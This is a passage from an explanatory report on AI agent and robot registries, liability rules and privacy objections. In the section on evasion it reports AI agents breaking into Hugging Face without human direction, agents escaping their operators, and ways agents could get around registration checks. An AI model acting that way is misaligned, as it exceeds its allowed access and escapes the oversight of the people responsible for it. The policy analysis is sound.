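| Stage | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
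| Turn 3 | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

Making the proofs took about 2 minutes and 40 seconds in total, while running the programs took less than a tenth of a second. Merchants can check a proof almost instantly, but making it delays the agent's side, which the authors accept only for high-security uses. The proofs also grew by about 250 KB at each stage, although the authors predict a constant size in the appendix. At that rate, an agent that took 100 turns would have to send a proof of about 25 MB.

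Registration also costs money, because Ethereum, the blockchain the system is built for, charges for computation in units called gas. Registering a user took 390,325 units, and registering an agent took 507,763. At ten billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, the two together would cost about 0.009 ether. Later updates cost about a quarter as much as registering an agent.

The evaluation covers cost and speed, but not how often the face check accepts the wrong person. A more basic weakness is that the proof covers the comparison between two lists of numbers and does not show that the camera took a new picture. A thief who controls the device and can read the stored template could presumably submit that template as the new photograph. The check is also inconvenient for honest users. If an agent needs its owner's face before every sensitive action, it cannot order stock for a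 shop while the owner is asleep.

An injured person would still need the name behind the user account. The institution that checked the user's identity presumably has it, but the paper gives no procedure for obtaining it. The public blockchain also groups all of a user's agents under one account, which is the kind of matching that pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent. Users get no reward for joining, so merchants would have to require the proofs.

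### Drafts for an internet standard

Several people have submitted designs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. These individual drafts are not adopted standards, and each lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is on its fifth revision, dated 26 October 2026, and has no intended status at the IETF. In the May version, Drake modelled the registry on the domain name system and tied the most trusted identities to security chips, so a thousand such identities would require a thousand devices. Human operators were "accommodated but not required", so the registry could list an agent for which nobody is responsible. Yao and Liu (2025), in *Digital Identity Management for AI Agent Communication Protocols*, come closer to Zhang's proposal by requiring that an agent's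 identity can describe its user. Both work for China Mobile, and their draft was due to expire in January 2026. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file listing an agent's identity, purpose and cryptographic keys.

The IETF has not settled the underlying questions either. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on tracing what agents do for their users. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the session took place at a later meeting in San Francisco. Participants there were still discussing whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without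 learning who granted it.

### The designs compared with Zhang's proposal

| Design | What it registers | Who holds the record | Who can see the principal | Why anyone would take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2024 | Each robot | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chan and colleagues | Each instance, roughly a chat session | The deployer | The deployer, and perhaps the government in high-stakes settings | Services or governments require IDs |
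| Hadfield and colleagues | Each agent, with a profile | A third-party registry | The registry, the authorities after harm, and businesses that the agent permits | Businesses refuse unidentified agents |
| Werbach | Each agent, in one of three tiers | A blockchain registry | Not settled | Limited liability and access to insurance |
| Lin and colleagues | Each agent's program and configuration, tied to a user | A public blockchain | Presumably the institution that checked the user | Merchants insist on proofs |

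## Objections to registration, and the replies

No published criticism of the proposal that names Zhang has turned up. The objections below are to registering robots and agents in general, and most of the lawyers, engineers and researchers cited were discussing other schemes or AI liability as a whole.

### Knowing whose robot it was does not settle who pays

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her ankle. One company built the robot, a second supplied the AI model that recognises people in its path, a third runs the delivery service, and a fourth owns the robot and leases it to the delivery service. Suppose also that the registry lists one responsible party per robot, in this case the delivery service.

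The pedestrian now knows whom to contact, and whom to sue if nobody answers. But the delivery service may reply that its staff did nothing wrong and that the robot failed to see her. She cannot tell from the registry entry whether that is true.

Accidents like this can have several causes at once, as Chen and colleagues explain in their guide for the law firm Han Kun. A model update may have changed what the robot recognises. The installer may have removed a safety limit, the customer may have enlarged the robot's work area, or a remote technician may have bypassed an approval step. The lawyers would divide responsibility according to actual control: who chose the model, who set the robot's permissions, who could update or stop it, and who made promises about its performance. They reject making one party bear all the responsibility. That is a problem for one-to-one mapping if the party on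 record also has to pay.

The companies can agree by contract who will reimburse whom, but they cannot contract out of their legal duties to the pedestrian.

Courts in China appear to take a similar view. In June 2026, Wang Jiangqiao of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court outlined "layered liability" rules for harm caused by AI-powered robots (Li, 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*). The phrase suggests that several companies can be responsible for one accident, each for its own part.

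National guidance followed on 7 September, when China's Supreme People's Court (2026) published *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on hearing disputes involving AI according to law"). Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance covers how judges should apply existing law and creates no new law. Its default rule is fault liability, so the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions its developer took or could have taken, and how far its user could foresee and control the harm. Zhao adds that the court chose this default because heavier liability might discourage innovation in a young industry.

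Physical products are treated differently. Sun (2026), a legal scholar, explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules") that AI products with a body, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability. Judges then ask whether the product was defective, taking into account its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and the user's control over it. A manufacturer in China is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. A delivery robot would presumably count as such a product, so the pedestrian's four possible claims might look like this:

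| Company | What might have gone wrong | What she would probably have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The brakes responded too late | A defect |
| Model supplier | An update made the robot worse at recognising people | Fault, unless the court treats the model as part of a defective robot |
| Delivery service | Staff sent the robot into a crowd where nobody had tested it | Fault |
| Owner | It skipped a repair | Fault |

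The registry entry gives her one of these four names and no help with the last column.

More than one party may be liable. If a defect in a car with driver assistance and a driver's mistake together cause a crash, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, as Liu Xi (2026) reports in *"临危甩锅"成历史！* ("No more passing the buck at the last second"). A court might well reason the same way about a delivery robot, even though it isn't a car.

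Liu also describes a draft revision of China's traffic law, which legislators first considered in August. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a self-driving car's traffic offences if the automated mode was on at the time, and the ordinary rules would apply if it was off. If the law treated delivery robots the same way, an investigator would need the robot's log to find out who was responsible, because a registry entry made months earlier could not show which mode the robot was in.

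The best reply to this objection also relies on logs. After a road accident, the guidance lets courts order whoever controls the vehicle's data to hand over complete event records. If a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. Cheng (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* ("The Supreme People's Court draws red lines for AI"), considers unequal access to evidence the worst problem in AI disputes: the developer has the algorithm, the operator has the data, and the victim often has nothing. But these powers help the pedestrian only if she knows of a company to sue. Once she has sued the delivery service, its records may lead her to the maker or the model supplier.

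The objection is therefore correct, and it is a reason to keep identification separate from liability, but it doesn't weaken the case for identification. Legislators could also make the registered party pay the pedestrian first and then recover the money from the other companies. She would avoid a dispute with four companies, but the delivery service would bear the loss if the company at fault was bankrupt or abroad. Zhang's wording allows either arrangement.

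The court does agree with Zhang that a machine cannot be the responsible party. As Zhao reads the September guidance, only the people and organisations that develop, provide or use an AI system can be responsible for it. The matter had still been under discussion in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the questions included whether agents should have legal status, including liability, according to the China specialist Samm Sacks in DigiChina's *Forum*.

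### The agent on record may have changed, or another agent may be at fault

The engineer Wu Hequan warned at the Wuzhen forum in November that agents, unlike ordinary apps, keep changing and can call on other agents, according to the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. These two traits cause different problems for a registry.

Suppose the delivery service registers its robot in January and attaches a safety certificate. By June the model supplier has updated the software four times, and the robot has adapted to its usual streets. The certificate no longer describes the robot accurately, but the same company still operates it. Such changes therefore make a record of an agent's characteristics much less reliable than a record of who is responsible for it. The record of responsibility goes out of date only when the robot is sold or leased to someone else, so a registry needs a rule that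 somebody must report these transfers.

Keeping the first kind of record accurate takes far more work. Chen and colleagues advise robot companies to keep six linked sets of records, including separate sets for who controls what, models and components, and permissions. A new supplier, model or use should trigger a fresh review before the robot is used again. A company can do this for its own products, but it would be hard to do in a national registry covering every robot and agent in the country.

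Cases in which one agent calls on others are harder to deal with. Suppose a delivery robot asks a mapping company's agent for a route. That agent gets wrong information about roadworks from a third company's agent and sends the robot past a school as the children are leaving. The registry correctly identifies the delivery service, which did nothing unusual. The parent-and-child links that Chan and colleagues proposed would not help either, since the agents belong to three different companies and exchanged messages without any of them creating another.

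An investigator would need those messages and a record of what each agent had permission to do. At the same forum, Chen Liang of Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, said identity, authorisation and responsibility should be part of every connection between agents. With such records, an investigator could find the agent that gave the wrong answer, but a judge would still have to decide whether the delivery service was careless to rely on it.

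Wu's objection is strong against a bare list of names, and logs would answer much of it. But the Han Kun lawyers warn that more logging is not always better, because companies should collect no more than they need and should protect trade secrets. They recommend keeping enough to establish which software version, permissions and tools were in use at the time of an accident.

### People who intend harm can stay off the register

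Someone who plans to use an agent for fraud has good reason not to register it, and an agent that escapes its operator's control may not identify itself. In one such case, in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing the attack. Hadfield and colleagues note that the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI even though there was no registry of agents to consult.

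Registration might have saved time. If the agents had presented identifiers, Hugging Face could have looked them up and asked OpenAI to shut them down during the attack. But an agent that is breaking in does not have to present an identifier, and one that gets in through a security flaw avoids the checks other visitors go through. A registry limited to products on sale would also leave out agents a company runs only for its own purposes.

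Hadfield and colleagues also want AI companies to publish "model deployment cards", regular reports on how their models behave in use. These might have been more useful here than a registry, which mostly helps after an attack. The reports could include attempts by agents to escape or to collude inside the company, so outsiders could learn of dangerous behaviour before an attack.

OpenAI is also unusually easy to hold to account, because it is well known and has a lot to lose. Hadfield and colleagues are more worried about people who cover their tracks, and about AI systems that have no human principal and run on poorly monitored computers. These agents would not appear in a registry, so their victims would be no better off than they are now. Zhang's mapping assumes that each machine has a responsible party, so it doesn't cover agents that have none.

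The main reply is that businesses can refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash. An anonymous agent may be able to write messages without help, but to do serious damage it will often need money, computing power or dangerous materials. There are fewer businesses supplying these than websites an agent can visit, and banks already check who their customers are.

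This reply is persuasive, but agents have at least three ways around a refusal. One is to pretend to be human. To catch such an agent, a business would have to test every visitor, so ordinary people would have to prove they are not AI. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is already non-human.

An agent can also use services that don't check whether it is registered. If banks turn it away, it may use cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That might restrain an agent acting on its own, but a criminal would tell the agent to use cryptocurrency.

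The third way is to break in, as the agents did at Hugging Face. A refusal works only on agents that ask for permission.

Robots are easier to control than software because they have bodies. A passer-by can notice that a robot has no code, and the police can seize it. China's ban on selling uncoded humanoids also puts pressure on a small number of manufacturers. People can still build a robot at home or scratch off its code, but a robot is harder to hide than a program on a rented server. So the objection that people can evade registration is weaker for the robots in Zhang's original proposal than for software agents.

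Registration is a poor defence against a determined attacker. It is more useful when an accident involves a company that has customers and premises and wants to stay in business, as most accidents with delivery robots probably do.

### A registry can become a means of surveillance and exclusion

A personal agent may hold information about its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A registry that records only the user's name would contain little of this. But if its staff must also certify that the agent is safe, they have to examine its model, the information it draws on and the tasks its user gives it. Companies and governments already hold much of this information separately. Such a registry would collect it in one place, where officials could search it quickly. Independent courts might limit what officials can see, but in an authoritarian state there may be nobody to enforce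 the limits.

The danger grows if the record is updated in real time. Sacks lists as an open question at the Shanghai conference whether humanoid robots should have ID cards from the factory to the end of their lives, so that somebody can monitor them in real time. China's humanoid platform already takes live readings, but these contain little information about people while the robots work in warehouses. In a home, a robot's cameras may record the family, and Chen and colleagues warn that access to household video can be high-risk even for a system that can only read it. The platform's known readings do not include video, but a government that wanted more data would already have a connection to the robots.

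One compromise is to register only the agents of businesses and governments, much as inspectors check restaurants but not private kitchens. A personal agent would carry an account identifier and perhaps the version of its AI model, and investigators would need a court order to learn more. This protects private life, but the boundary is hard to draw. A shopkeeper may use the same agent to order stock and book a family holiday, and a fraudster could describe a scam agent as personal. It would be better to base the requirements on what the agent is trying to do. Under Hadfield and colleagues' design, a business can ask for more information when a transaction is riskier, whoever owns the agent.

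The main privacy protection proposed is pseudonymity, which means that each business sees a different identifier and the authorities can obtain the principal's name only through legal process after harm. This protects customers well against tracking by shops but less well against governments, because the registry can still connect the identifiers, and legal process protects people only where judges can refuse an official's request. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a centralised registry could expose sensitive information and suggest that a neutral party hold the data, but this achieves little if the state controls that party too. A design that is reasonably safe in one country could therefore be dangerous in another.

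Registration would get its force from banks and shops turning away unregistered agents, but this would also shut out people who cannot register. For example, the service run by Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC requires an identity document and an internet domain, which is a small burden for a company but a larger one for a student with a home-made agent.

Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to use and often do not know who runs it. If a registry listed the developer as the responsible party for every copy, a volunteer could have to answer for thousands of agents run by strangers. Cheng argues that blanket strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies.

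Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives these developers some protection. People who release code modules for free and disclose their functions and safety risks may escape liability, as *People's Court Daily* reports in *以人为本智能向善* (2026) ("People first, AI for good"). But this rule is in the guidance's section on intellectual property, so it may not help a developer whose code contributed to a broken ankle. Elsewhere, the court tells judges more generally to consider the differences between open and closed models, including how far anyone can control them.

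A registry could avoid most of this problem by listing whoever runs an agent, not the developers who wrote its code. That fits Zhang's wording, since he asked for a responsible party for each robot, not for each of its components. Hobbyists who run open-source agents at home would then have to register. Exempting agents that cannot spend money or move around in public would spare many of them, but it would also exempt an agent that only makes scam calls.
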